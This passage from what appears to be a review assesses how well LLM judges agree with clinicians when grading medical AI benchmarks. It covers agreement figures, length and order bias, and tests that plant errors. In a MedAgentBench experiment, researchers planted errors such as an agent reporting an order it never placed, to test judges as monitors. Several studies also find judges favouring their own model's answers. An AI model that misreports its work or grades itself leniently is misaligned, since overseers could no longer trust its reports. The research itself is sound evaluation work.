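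The graders had an easier test than the physicians, because the graders were compared with the final labels, which contain fewer mistakes than one physician's verdicts. If the two physicians made mistakes independently, their 75.6% agreement implies that each was right about 86% of the time. The best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, matched the final labels about 85% of the time, so it was about as good as one physician. The physicians' own agreement with the final labels was 0.858 and 0.898, though their verdicts had helped determine those labels.

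Hisada and colleagues also ran graders in English on 52 cases for which OpenAI has published physicians' verdicts. The graders agreed with those physicians less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with each other (0.728), the reverse of the earlier comparison. This side check was small, with 852 physician labels, but it is the more direct comparison because graders and physicians faced the same test.

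Longer reasoning did not help the chosen grader, Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because case-specific criteria leave little to reason about. It scored 0.851 when it answered directly, and 0.820 and 0.825 at two levels of reasoning.

In *ClinConsensus*, two groups of physicians each gave 82,500 verdicts on 11 models' answers to 250 cases, a far larger sample than in the other checks. One group had 90 members, mostly residents, and the other had 45, nearly all more senior. The groups agreed with each other at an average macro-F1 of 0.772. GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, agreed with the two groups at 0.779 and 0.738, an average of 0.759. It therefore agreed with the physicians nearly as closely as the two groups agreed with each other.

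Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 0.777 without special training and 0.826 after Zheng and colleagues trained it on about 52,000 physician verdicts, slightly better than GPT-5.1. The trained model agreed with each group more closely than the groups agreed with each other. This is possible because a judge that has learned the typical physician's verdict avoids some of the individual lapses in both groups. The researchers tested it on answers from models it had not seen in training, but they did not separate the training and test data by case. It may therefore have already learned how physicians apply some of the same criteria, and it could do worse on new cases.

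*LiveMedBench*'s grader is clearly worse than physicians. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collect new cases every week from four online medical communities, so that models cannot have seen them in training. A small language model turns physicians' replies to each case into criteria, and GPT-4.1 grades the models' answers against them. On 292 criteria from 50 cases, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.76 with physicians, while two physicians reached 0.89 with each other. If the labels were balanced, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the physicians about 24% of the time, more than twice as often as the physicians disagreed with each other. Yan and colleagues nevertheless say that their grader "effectively proxies human judgment".

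Their stronger evidence is for using criteria at all. The grader's scores for whole answers correlated with the physicians' at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a judge that gave an overall score without criteria. With 50 cases, the intervals overlap, running from about 0.31 to 0.71 and from about zero to 0.50. The physicians had also graded with the same criteria as GPT-4.1, which somewhat favors it in the comparison. The two physicians rejected 4% and 9% of the criteria, or one criterion in every two to four cases at six criteria per case.

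*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) has the best-designed of these checks. Every criterion that states a medical claim links to a passage in a guideline or textbook. A judge running on gpt-oss-120b graded answers about real laboratory reports, and three chief physicians who had not written the criteria graded 159 of them. The judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 (interval 0.915 to 0.945) against the physicians' majority. The physicians averaged 0.904 when each was compared with the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. Leaving out each physician's own vote makes the comparison with the judge close to fair.

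Zhao and colleagues also state that the judge would pass if its macro-F1 was at or above the lower quartile of the three physicians' values, or if its 95% interval included their average. Both conditions are weak, although this judge did well enough that the weakness did not matter. With only three physicians, the lower quartile lies between the lowest and middle values, so the first condition is lenient. The second is worse because it is easier to meet in a smaller study. With 30 answers instead of 159, the interval would be more than twice as wide, and a judge with a macro-F1 of about 0.875 would pass.

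Hisada and colleagues used a stricter rule to choose between graders, a non-inferiority test against the best candidate with a margin of 0.03. A small sample makes this test harder to pass, as it should. But the test only compares graders with each other, so it cannot show that the best one is good enough.

The figures below are macro-F1, except for MedHELM's.

| Benchmark | Sample | Judge's agreement | Clinicians' agreement |
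|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physician-labelled subset | 0.57–0.71 with physicians | 0.57–0.73 with each other |
| MedHELM | 56 texts | ICC 0.47 with the average of at least two clinicians | ICC 0.43 with each other |
| LiveMedBench | 292 criteria | 0.76 with physicians | 0.89 with each other |
| ClinConsensus | 82,500 verdicts per group | 0.76 with each group, on average | 0.77 between groups |
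| JHealthBench-L | 997 criteria | 0.85 with settled labels | 0.76 with each other |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,296 verdicts | 0.93 with the majority of three | 0.90 with the other two |

The figures in the table cannot be used to rank the judges, because some criteria are easier to check than others. For example, it is easier to check whether an answer calculates a liver score correctly than whether it gives enough context, and physicians also agree more on the calculation. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, the judge reached 0.968 on calculations and 0.848 on whether an answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient. Physicians averaged 0.962 and 0.801 on the same criteria.

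The judge fell below the physicians' average only on critical errors, at 0.906 compared with 0.930. The interval is wide (0.825 to 0.970), so this may be chance. But these verdicts matter more than the others because an answer with any critical error gets no points. A single false alarm can therefore reduce a good answer's score to zero, while a dangerous answer can keep full credit for everything else if the judge misses one error.

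### Why a ranking can survive poor grading

Suppose model A meets 60% of the criteria and model B meets 50%. A judge that gets one verdict in five wrong, equally often for met and unmet criteria and for both models, would score them at 56% and 50%. The gap shrinks, but A is still ahead. With thousands of criteria, random mistakes are unlikely to reverse the order.

Suppose another judge never credits a missing point but overlooks 30% of the points present in A's answers, which tend to be indirect, and 10% of those in B's. It scores A at 42% and B at 45%, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

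| | Model A | Model B | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of criteria met | 60% | 50% | – |
| First judge: equally unreliable for both | 56% | 50% | 80% |
| Second judge: harsher on A | 42% | 45% | 88.5% |

The second judge agrees with the correct grades more often but still ranks the models incorrectly, and grading more cases would only make that ranking look more certain. So agreement on single criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking, which requires a judge whose mistakes do not favour one model over another.

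ClinConsensus has the best data on this. GPT-5.1 was a much harsher grader than physicians, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for two groups of physicians. But for every model, it marked fewer criteria as met than the physician-trained judge did, so much of its harshness affected all of them. The two judges' rankings of the 11 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.79. The reported Kendall's tau was 0.636, which means the judges put 45 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. Both ranked GPT-5.2 first, and their top threes had two models in common.

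That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to support each model's position in the table. It also compares one judge with another. Comparing the judges with a ranking based on the physicians' verdicts on the same 11 models would be a more direct test.

In Japan, a faulty rubric left the ranking mostly intact for a similar reason. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with the localized criteria and with a plain machine translation of the originals. In a chest pain case from Brazil, the translated criterion awarded 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 replies did so, but 48 met the criterion when it named Japan's number, 119. The translated criterion was clinically inappropriate in Japan, but it gave no model an advantage because all of them failed it.

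Where the replies were identical, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria changed after localization. About 7.3% of verdicts changed when the grader graded unchanged criteria again, so localization itself caused much of the change. The two rankings were still similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817, equivalent to 139 of 153 pairs being in the same order. The average score rose by only 2.7 points.

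High figures like this are easier to get when the models differ greatly. The 18 models included small ones that scored under 30% and commercial ones that scored over 60%, which almost any grader could tell apart. Models with closer scores did change places. The Japanese medical model Weblab-MedLLM ranked third with translated criteria, two points ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol, but fourth with localized criteria, six points behind it. A developer choosing between those two models would have been misled, even though the overall ranking hardly changed.

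### When the judge's mistakes depend on the model

Some models' answers seem harder to grade than others. In ClinConsensus, the two groups of physicians agreed at 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's answers, but at 0.715 on Claude Opus 4.6's and 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's. Zheng and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to answers that are broadly sensible but leave things implicit. For a patient with diabetes, high blood pressure and chest tightness, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview with warning signs, but several criteria required more explicit detail, such as exactly when to seek emergency care. The groups' macro-F1 on that answer was 0.253, well below what guessing would give, which suggests they were applying opposite standards. Their macro-F1 on Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same case was 0.921.

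A judge that requires explicit wording will therefore mark some models down more than others, and physicians disagree on whether it should. Part of the difference may arise because the number of physicians who graded each model varied. Still, an average macro-F1 over all models would not show the problem. Developers could report the judge's agreement with physicians, and its leniency or harshness, separately for each model.

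Zhao and colleagues' check could not have detected such a difference, because all 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It shows that the judge grades that model's answers about as well as a physician does, but the benchmark ranks ten models. The check also left out the standardized scenarios, which account for 49% of the available points, more than the laboratory cases do.

A model can also raise its score by writing longer answers. Zhao and colleagues used a method from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of real clinicians' chats, and asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores rose by about 5.8 points for every 1,000 extra characters. Some of that increase may be deserved, since a longer answer can contain more of what the patient needs. When the researchers adjusted for length, the ranking on the laboratory cases stayed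 the same, but on the standardized scenarios Kimi-K3 overtook Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro for second place.

The choice of cases may affect the ranking more than the choice of judge. The rank correlation for the ten models between the standardized scenarios and the laboratory cases was only 0.19, with an interval from −0.51 to 0.73. OpenEvidence, a medical system, ranked seventh on the scenarios and first on the laboratory cases. A hospital that wants help with laboratory reports would learn little from a correct ranking on the standardized scenarios.

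A hospital also cannot tell from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough. It needs the scores for that, and the scores depend on the judge. All nine graders in the Japanese study gave lower scores than those based on the physicians' final labels, by 5 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 22 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Switching the grader from Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-6.1-Sol could therefore lower a model's score by about 17 points for the same answers.

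## Comparisons of judges and clinicians criterion by criterion

Benchmark developers usually check a judge because they want to use it. Researchers who set out only to evaluate judges, and who reported each criterion separately, found less favourable results. A judge can agree with clinicians on clarity but not on completeness or harm, and an overall agreement figure would hide this difference.

### Early tests on patients' questions

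*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their own field, and had GPT-4 make the same comparisons. In dietetics, GPT-4 agreed with the experts' overall preference 64% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 75% of the time. In mental health, the figures were 60% and 72%. Guessing would give about 50%.

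GPT-4 agreed with laypeople more than with the experts. Ten laypeople in each field compared the same answers, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models mostly on laypeople's preferences. In the written reasons, GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts wanted only as much detail as a patient could use. One psychologist worried that a long list of symptoms would alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4's explanations also tended not to mention harmful advice that the experts had noticed.

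These figures are rough. The judge's overall results are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 questions counted once, so 64% would be 16 matches and 80% would be 20. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question. The paper reports a highly significant difference between experts and laypeople, but a difference between 20 and 16 matches could easily be due to chance, so the test presumably counted each person's rating separately.

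*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) found that models' agreement with human raters differed greatly between criteria. Five open models graded 1,080 answers to simple health questions on eight criteria, and the study compared their grades with the median of three raters with clinical or public health training. On average, the models matched this median for 98% of answers on agreement with scientific consensus, but for 49% on empathy. The match rate also varied between models, from 13% to 89% on missing content and from 41% to 91% on the extent of possible harm.

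The high scores are less impressive than they look because nearly all the answers had the same label on some criteria. Two of the models, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, had identical accuracy on all eight criteria, probably because both gave almost every answer the most common label. Diekmann and colleagues tried to rule this out for the scientific consensus criterion by testing the judges on 35 plausible but false answers written by ChatGPT. The judges failed on only one, which wrongly stated that people can catch Kyasanur Forest disease, a tick-borne infection, from unpasteurized milk. Diekmann and colleagues did no similar test for harm or missing content.

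### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues tested five judges on 524 questions from Rwandan community health workers, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. For each question, two doctors scored answers from up to five models and one local clinician on the 11 criteria, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. The judges received the same rubric and four scored examples.

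The researchers decided in advance to count a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. No judge met this standard on more than four criteria.

| Judge | Equivalent criteria, of 11 | Overall tendency | Odds ratio for longer answers | Change in the gap to doctors in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Inconclusive | 2.57 | +0.05 points |
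| MedGemma | 3 | Lenient | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsh | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Lenient | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Lenient | 1.98 | −0.13 |

The odds of a higher score were 5.8 times as high with Gemini as with the doctors, and only a third as high with GPT-5. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight. A jury that averaged the five judges equally was equivalent to the doctors on only one criterion, and the best weighted jury was equivalent on five. Five is probably an overestimate, because the jury's weights came from the same doctors' scores it was tested against.

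Equivalence here also concerns only average scores. If doctors give two answers a 2 and a 4 and the judge gives them a 4 and a 2, the averages match although the judge is wrong about both. Agreement on individual answers was poor. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors, and 0.53 between two judges. The doctors' figure comes from scores they had already discussed, which raises it. The judges agreed more with each other than with the doctors, which may be one reason why combining them helped so little.

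All the judges gave nearly all of about 3,000 answers a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the doctors saw differences between answers. Such a judge would be useless for monitoring bias, since its score would stay the same however biased the system became. But it isn't clear how much of what the doctors marked down was bias in the usual sense. The judges had no such uniform problem with a related criterion, understanding of the local context.

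Except for GPT-5, the judges were also too forgiving of irrelevant content. The judges were not consistently too forgiving of omissions. The odds ratios in the table show the factor by which the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. The ratio was 1.20 for the doctors and 2.57 for Claude. Claude was the judge closest to the doctors on average, but it still gave far more credit for length than they did, although all the judges had been prompted to ignore length.

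The doctors also favoured answers by fellow clinicians. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as high when a clinician had written the answer. When model judges scored answers from their own model family, the corresponding ratio was 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5 and close to 1 for GPT-OSS. Williams and colleagues call the doctors' preference a bias, and perhaps the doctors did favour a familiar style. But the local clinicians may also have known better what a health worker in a Rwandan village can do, in which case the doctors were right to prefer their answers. The ratings don't show which explanation is correct.

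Four of the five judges were further from the doctors' scores in Kinyarwanda than in English, although the change for Gemini was uncertain. The juries' distance from the doctors' scores hardly changed. These differences may not be due to language alone, because the two languages had different questions and one of the answering models, Meditron, could not write Kinyarwanda. But MedGemma's error was 0.24 points larger in Kinyarwanda, which is more than the margin for equivalence, so a developer could not assume that a judge approved in English would work in Kinyarwanda.

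*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites these results and concludes that developers should validate a judge separately on every criterion. They could then use the judge for the criteria it passes and leave the others to clinicians. This would save less time than it seems, because a doctor who scores only harm and bias still has to read the whole answer.

### Four kinds of German clinical text

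Pakull and colleagues compared six open-weight judges with specialists at the University Hospital in Essen. They left out commercial models because European data protection law restricts sending patients' data to outside servers. They tested each judge with a plain prompt, one with detailed rules and one with examples, and also combined three of the judges into a jury.

| Text | Sample | Experts per text | Format | Result |
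|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | 105 | 3 or 4 | Pointwise | All judges had a larger average error than the experts |
| Summaries of nursing records | 97 | At least 4 | Pointwise | Most judges were about as close as the experts |
| Discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | 35 pairs | 4 | Pairwise | No judge matched the experts overall |
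| Letters explaining treatment advice to cancer patients | 710 sections | 2 | Pass-or-fail | Judges caught 13% to 90% of serious errors |

A judge that does well in one format may do badly in another, but the study can't show whether the format is the cause, because each set of texts had only one format.

Pakull and colleagues measured decision impact, meaning how many results change when a judge replaces the expert panel. They chose a well-performing judge for each format. The chosen judges scored 57.2% of pointwise ratings differently from the panel (interval 48.5% to 64.8%), named a different winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons (26.9% to 58.4%) and missed 10.2% of serious errors in the letters (5% to 18%).

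The first figure looks worst but is the hardest to interpret. Replacing the panel with a single clinician would also change many scores. The experts' own average error was 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries. If most of their differences were one point, a single expert would have changed about half of the report scores too. A changed score also may not change a decision. If a hospital accepts any summary that scores at least 3, it will accept a summary whether it scores 4 or 5.

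The direction of the errors is more worrying. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the judge used here, overrated accuracy on the report summaries by 0.66 points on average and underrated thoroughness by 0.48. On the nursing summaries, it underrated thoroughness by 1.05. Because it also greatly overrated succinctness, a developer who relied on its scores would tend to make summaries longer and be falsely reassured about errors. This pattern fits the preference for detail in dietetics and mental health and the tolerance of irrelevant content in Rwanda. But a developer could not correct the scores with one fixed adjustment per criterion, since the judge overrated usefulness on the report summaries and underrated it on the nursing summaries.

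The pairwise percentages fit 175 verdicts, five for each of the 35 pairs. The experts preferred the clinician's summary in 148, preferred the model's in 13, and called 14 a tie. The judge disagreed with the experts on 73 verdicts, whereas always choosing the clinician's summary would have produced only 27 disagreements. Even so, the judge preferred the clinician's summary in two-thirds of its verdicts, so a hospital using it would still have concluded correctly that the clinicians' summaries were better overall, but by a much smaller margin.

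For the letters, two oncologists marked errors independently, and a section counted as faulty if either found a major or critical one. Some of the missed errors may therefore be ones that only one oncologist considered serious. The judge that missed 10.2% also raised many false alarms. If its AC1 of 0.52 refers to the same labels, it must have wrongly flagged about 200 of roughly 620 sound sections, so about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. Clinicians who checked every flag would still read only about 40% of the sections, so the judge might be worthwhile as a first filter if the hospital could accept the missed errors.

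### Reversing the order, and texts on which experts agree

A pairwise judge should give the same verdict whichever text comes first. Pakull and colleagues showed the six judges every pair in both orders, and the judges reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of comparisons. The medical model, MedGemma, was the least stable. It matched the experts 54% of the time when the clinician's summary came first and 30% when it came second. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 48%.

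Pakull and colleagues also conclude that all the judges favoured text written by a model. When the clinician's summary moved from first to second place, MedGemma switched to the model's version in 32% of comparisons and to the clinician's in 2%. But a judge that favours whichever text comes first would produce the same pattern, because the move puts the model's text first. The figures for another judge, Mistral's Magistral, fit this explanation. It switched towards the model's text in 24% of comparisons and away from it in 5%, and its accuracy fell by the difference, 19 points.

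The judge chose the model's summary in 34% of verdicts, compared with 7% for the experts, but this is not clear evidence of such a bias either. The experts nearly always preferred the clinician's text, so almost any mistake by the judge would favour the model. The study shows that the order of the summaries matters and that the judges often failed to choose the better one, but not that they preferred a model's writing as such.

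The judges' pointwise scores also diverged most from the experts' on the texts where the experts agreed most. This would be alarming, because those texts should be the easiest. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the whole distribution of the judge's scores with that of the experts' scores. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

If four experts all give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1, the maximum. If the experts give it 3, 4, 4 and 5, the same 5 from the judge produces a divergence of only 0.55, because one expert chose that score too. Pakull and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is stricter where experts agree. The judges' ordinary average error was slightly smaller on those texts, so the finding doesn't mean that the judges did worst on the easy texts. It is still useful, because a judge that is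 lenient on nearly every text can go unnoticed when the experts are divided but not when they are unanimous.

### Newer models and better prompts

Many of these judges were small or are now old, and most had simple prompts. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three more recent commercial models with physicians' scores from earlier studies. The table shows how often a judge's score differed from the physicians' by at most one point on a five-point scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on other scales.

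| What the judge scored | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses for published hospital cases | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, on a 19-point rubric | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| Decisions about treatment and tests | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% |

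On three of the five tasks, the best judge matched or beat the physicians. By weighted kappa, the best judge for each task was at most 0.03 below the physicians on every task except diagnostic reasoning. Most tasks therefore had a good judge, but no single model was good at all of them, and a developer needs physicians' scores to choose one.

A model's leniency also changed from task to task. Claude gave the published cases an average of 71% of the available points, compared with 88% from physicians, but scored the emergency cases slightly higher than physicians did. Both tasks used the same scale for rating diagnoses. A correction that raised Claude's scores on the published cases would have made its scores on the emergency cases worse.

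Changing the prompt did not reliably raise agreement with clinicians. Buckley and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. Adding five scored examples lowered agreement on consultation notes from 76% to 67%, and an automatic prompt optimizer lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Agreement rose on other tasks. Training the model on physicians' scores raised agreement on all five tasks.

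In Essen, detailed rules increased every judge's average error on pointwise scores, even though the rules came from the handbook used to train the human raters. Pakull and colleagues suggest that written rules override the meaning a model has already learned for a word such as "thorough". Examples reduced pointwise error for three of the five models tested and improved pairwise accuracy for all six judges. But their effect on the share of errors caught in the letters ranged from a 15-point drop to a 17-point gain.

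These experiments mostly changed how the prompt explained the task. Williams and colleagues suggest adding information instead, such as Rwandan clinical guidelines and local disease patterns. This seems more promising where a judge lacks knowledge, but it would not correct a bias toward long answers.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared answers from four AI systems on accuracy, usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Three of the systems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the same pairs of answers. They generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, was the best system, but disagreed with them on the order of the other three.

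The four systems form six pairs on each criterion, or 30 pairs across the five criteria. The reported correlations imply that Gemini ordered 22 of these pairs the same way as the physicians, Claude 19 and GPT-5.5 12. A jury of the judges matched the physicians on 14, and guessing would match on 15. GPT-5.5's agreement was low largely because it rated its own answers highly, while the physicians ranked them last on every criterion.

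Some of the other disagreements mean little. The physicians' results for Gemini and Claude on accuracy were less than one percentage point apart, so a judge that reversed their order made only a small error. The physicians also agreed poorly with each other (weighted kappas of 0.09 to 0.38). OpenEvidence ran the survey, took most of the questions from its own users, and received completed surveys from only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted. This matters more for the claim that OpenEvidence is best than for the comparison of judges, but both depend on the same ratings.

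### Narrower questions and a better reference

Part of the problem may be asking for a score from 1 to 5 on something as broad as completeness. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed rubric helps. Three models judged whether answers to patients left out anything important, using a three-point scale, a five-point scale with defined levels of harm, or a checklist specific to each question.

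On 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, the judges did little better than guessing at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, whichever rubric they used. The best result was 0.56 on a measure of how often a judge would score a complete answer above an incomplete one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers as incomplete but did not make them much better at identifying the ones that were. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones.

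Even when a judge and the reference both called an answer incomplete, they often disagreed about what was missing. They fully agreed in 24.6% of these cases and named entirely different omissions in 30.2%, though these percentages are approximate because another language model compared the reasons. In one case, about a pregnant user who asked about lifting weights, the clinician said the answer lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge said it lacked advice on when to stop and seek care. A developer who used the judge's explanations to improve a chatbot could easily fix the wrong thing.

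This evidence against checklists is limited, because a language model wrote the checklist for the 540 answers and could have left out the same points that a judge would miss. DeLucia and colleagues also tested judges with clinicians' own criteria from HealthBench, where they scored 0.85 to 0.93, but set that result aside because GPT-4.1 had produced the reference by applying the same criteria. Their study therefore doesn't establish whether a clinician's checklist would solve the problem, though the better results on benchmarks with case-specific criteria suggest that it helps. The three judges were also fairly weak models, the strongest being GPT-5 Mini.

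Completeness was the weak point even in a study where the judge otherwise did well. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee rated 640 answers about eye problems. On accuracy, the judge's kappa was 0.79 with the ophthalmologist and 0.75 with the trainee, compared with 0.66 between the two doctors. The pattern was almost identical for empathy, so the poor empathy results in the study by Diekmann and colleagues do not hold for every judge and rubric. On completeness, the judge's kappas with the two doctors were 0.44 and 0.47, compared with 0.57 between the doctors.

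Some of the poor results also come from clinicians disagreeing with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, one clinician found that 52% of answers dealt properly with missing facts, and a second, working independently, found that 70% did. Four recent judges accepted between 66% and 84%, so all four were more lenient than the first clinician, but at least one was slightly stricter than the second. The test's design made disagreement more likely, because it created the missing facts by cutting off the end of the user's message, and 14 of the 33 shortened questions in the sample could still be answered.

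Inconsistency among clinicians cannot explain all of their disagreement with the judges. Random differences between clinicians lower agreement, but they would not cause a judge to score nearly every report summary too high for succinctness, as gpt-oss-120b did. The experts in Essen agreed almost perfectly with each other on those summaries (Gwet's coefficient 0.96). In Rwanda, Gemini was far more lenient than the doctors and GPT-5 was far harsher, so at least one of the two models must have been wrong, regardless of any errors by the doctors.

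Williams and colleagues point out that a judge may also disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the truth. Whether this is possible depends on the criterion. Doctors decide whether a summary is short enough for a busy doctor, so a judge that disagrees with nearly all of them about length is wrong. Accuracy is a matter of fact, and someone can check the disputed sentence against the original report. In one such dispute, the jury tested by Rouillard and colleagues was right.

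## Experiments that change the text or the judge and watch the score

Some tests of a judge need few clinicians because they check only whether the score changes when it should. Rewording an answer without changing its medical content should leave the score the same, while multiplying a dose in it by ten should lower the score. The person who makes the change already knows which result is correct, so clinicians do not have to grade the texts, although they may need to confirm that a planted error matters.

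A judge has to pass both kinds of test, because one that gave every answer a 3 would never react to rewording, and one that flagged every answer would catch every planted error. In their review of 49 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues recommend presenting the same content in a different order and on a different scoring scale, and varying the patient's race, gender or income in otherwise equivalent cases. They suggest, as a starting point, that order and scale should change scores by less than 5%. They also recommend planting errors that range from minor to life-threatening, to see whether the judge can tell them apart.

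### Planted errors in an AI agent's work

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested LLM judges on agents' actions rather than on text. It used MedAgentBench, a simulated patient-record system in which AI agents look up laboratory results, place orders and report back. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs, most by agents and the rest scripted, and planted one error in each of 416 copies. In some copies the agent ordered ten times the right dose, acted on the wrong patient's record, skipped a required laboratory check, or reported an order it never placed. Another 60 copies contained only harmless edits, such as reordered fields. Six open models judged each run separately.

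Ghafouri's main measure is the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of their correct originals it flagged. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows the six judges' average score when told to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Errors that left the final answer unchanged | Errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
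| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The top row shows why the correct originals are necessary. Judges who saw only the final answer flagged 79% of the 12 errors rated most dangerous, but they could not have noticed these errors because none of them changed the final answer. The judges were flagging that kind of task whether or not anything was wrong, and a study that reported only the catch rate would have counted those flags as detected errors.

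When the judges could see everything, they were good at detecting wrong patients, doses, units and codes (0.83 to 0.93). They were worst at detecting when the agent cited a value that contradicted the record (0.45). Seeing the agent's reasoning made them worse at this, perhaps because the reasoning presented the false value as fact. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts, and in nine the judge's explanation mentioned the discrepancy but did not treat it as a reason to flag the run. A clearer instruction might fix that, but it could not supply missing medical knowledge.

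The evidence on severity is limited because Ghafouri assigned the severity levels by rule, without clinicians, and nine of the 12 most dangerous errors were overdoses. MedGemma missed four of those overdoses. The other five judges, including Google's general-purpose model of the same size, missed none.

Errors are also much rarer in practice than in this experiment. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's flags would be correct, rising to about 63% if 5% were faulty. Adding a simple rule-based program helped more than adding judges. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the errors and the program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The program found every skipped laboratory check, which MedAgentBench's grader always missed, while the judges found the wrong codes, which the program could not detect. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the program's rules, so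 this combination would probably miss more of the errors that agents make on their own.

When the judges reassessed a run, they gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. An invariance test therefore needs a comparison in which the judges repeat the assessment with nothing changed, like the one Hisada and colleagues ran in Japan.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Language model judges can find planted errors more easily than real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges of AI-written clinical notes. On false or altered content, the same judge scored 0.939 for errors constructed by the researchers but 0.827 for errors curated by physicians. According to Ghafouri's summary of the paper, judges were close to guessing on omissions, which fits the poor results on completeness in comparisons with clinicians. On real notes from commercial products, the judges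 caught more omissions than in the experiment but also raised many more false alarms. A hospital could not simply adopt the experiment's thresholds, though an improved prompt still caught more omissions than the original judge, with half the false alarms.

The size of a score drop also needs a standard to compare it with. *DongYuan* (2026), a paper on a system that combines Chinese and Western medicine to diagnose digestive disorders, tested its judge on two versions of expert-approved answers. One was a faithful paraphrase, and the other read just as fluently but had important medical facts changed. The altered answers scored 38.3% lower overall and 47.0% lower on freedom from invented content. On safety, where the changes involved contraindications, they scored only 29.7% lower.

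The developers had defined strong discrimination as a score drop of more than 40%. Neither the overall score nor the safety score dropped that much, yet the developers describe the judge as sensitive and robust. On average, an answer with a safety error kept about 70% of the safety score given to the version without the error, which could be enough to pass a hospital's threshold.

One perturbation result looks much worse in a review than in the original study. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.78 on unaltered medical concepts but only 0.24 on altered ones. The figures come from *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, in which Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with depression and checked whether the patients' statements matched their medical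 profiles. Nearly all did, so annotators could have agreed by marking every concept accurate. To prevent this, the researchers replaced 292 of the 1,786 concepts with similar but clinically different ones, such as "prehypertension" for "hypertension".

The 0.78 is for all 1,786 concepts, including the altered ones, so it is not the figure for unaltered text. The human annotators' agreement with each other also fell sharply, from 0.73 on the full set to 0.30 on the altered concepts. Both scores fell in large part because most of the altered concepts were inaccurate, and kappa is low when one label dominates. The reported scores imply that the judge agreed with the humans on just over three-quarters of the altered concepts, and that the two humans agreed with each other about as often. For the label "inaccurate", the judge's F1 score was 0.87, compared with 0.85 between the humans.

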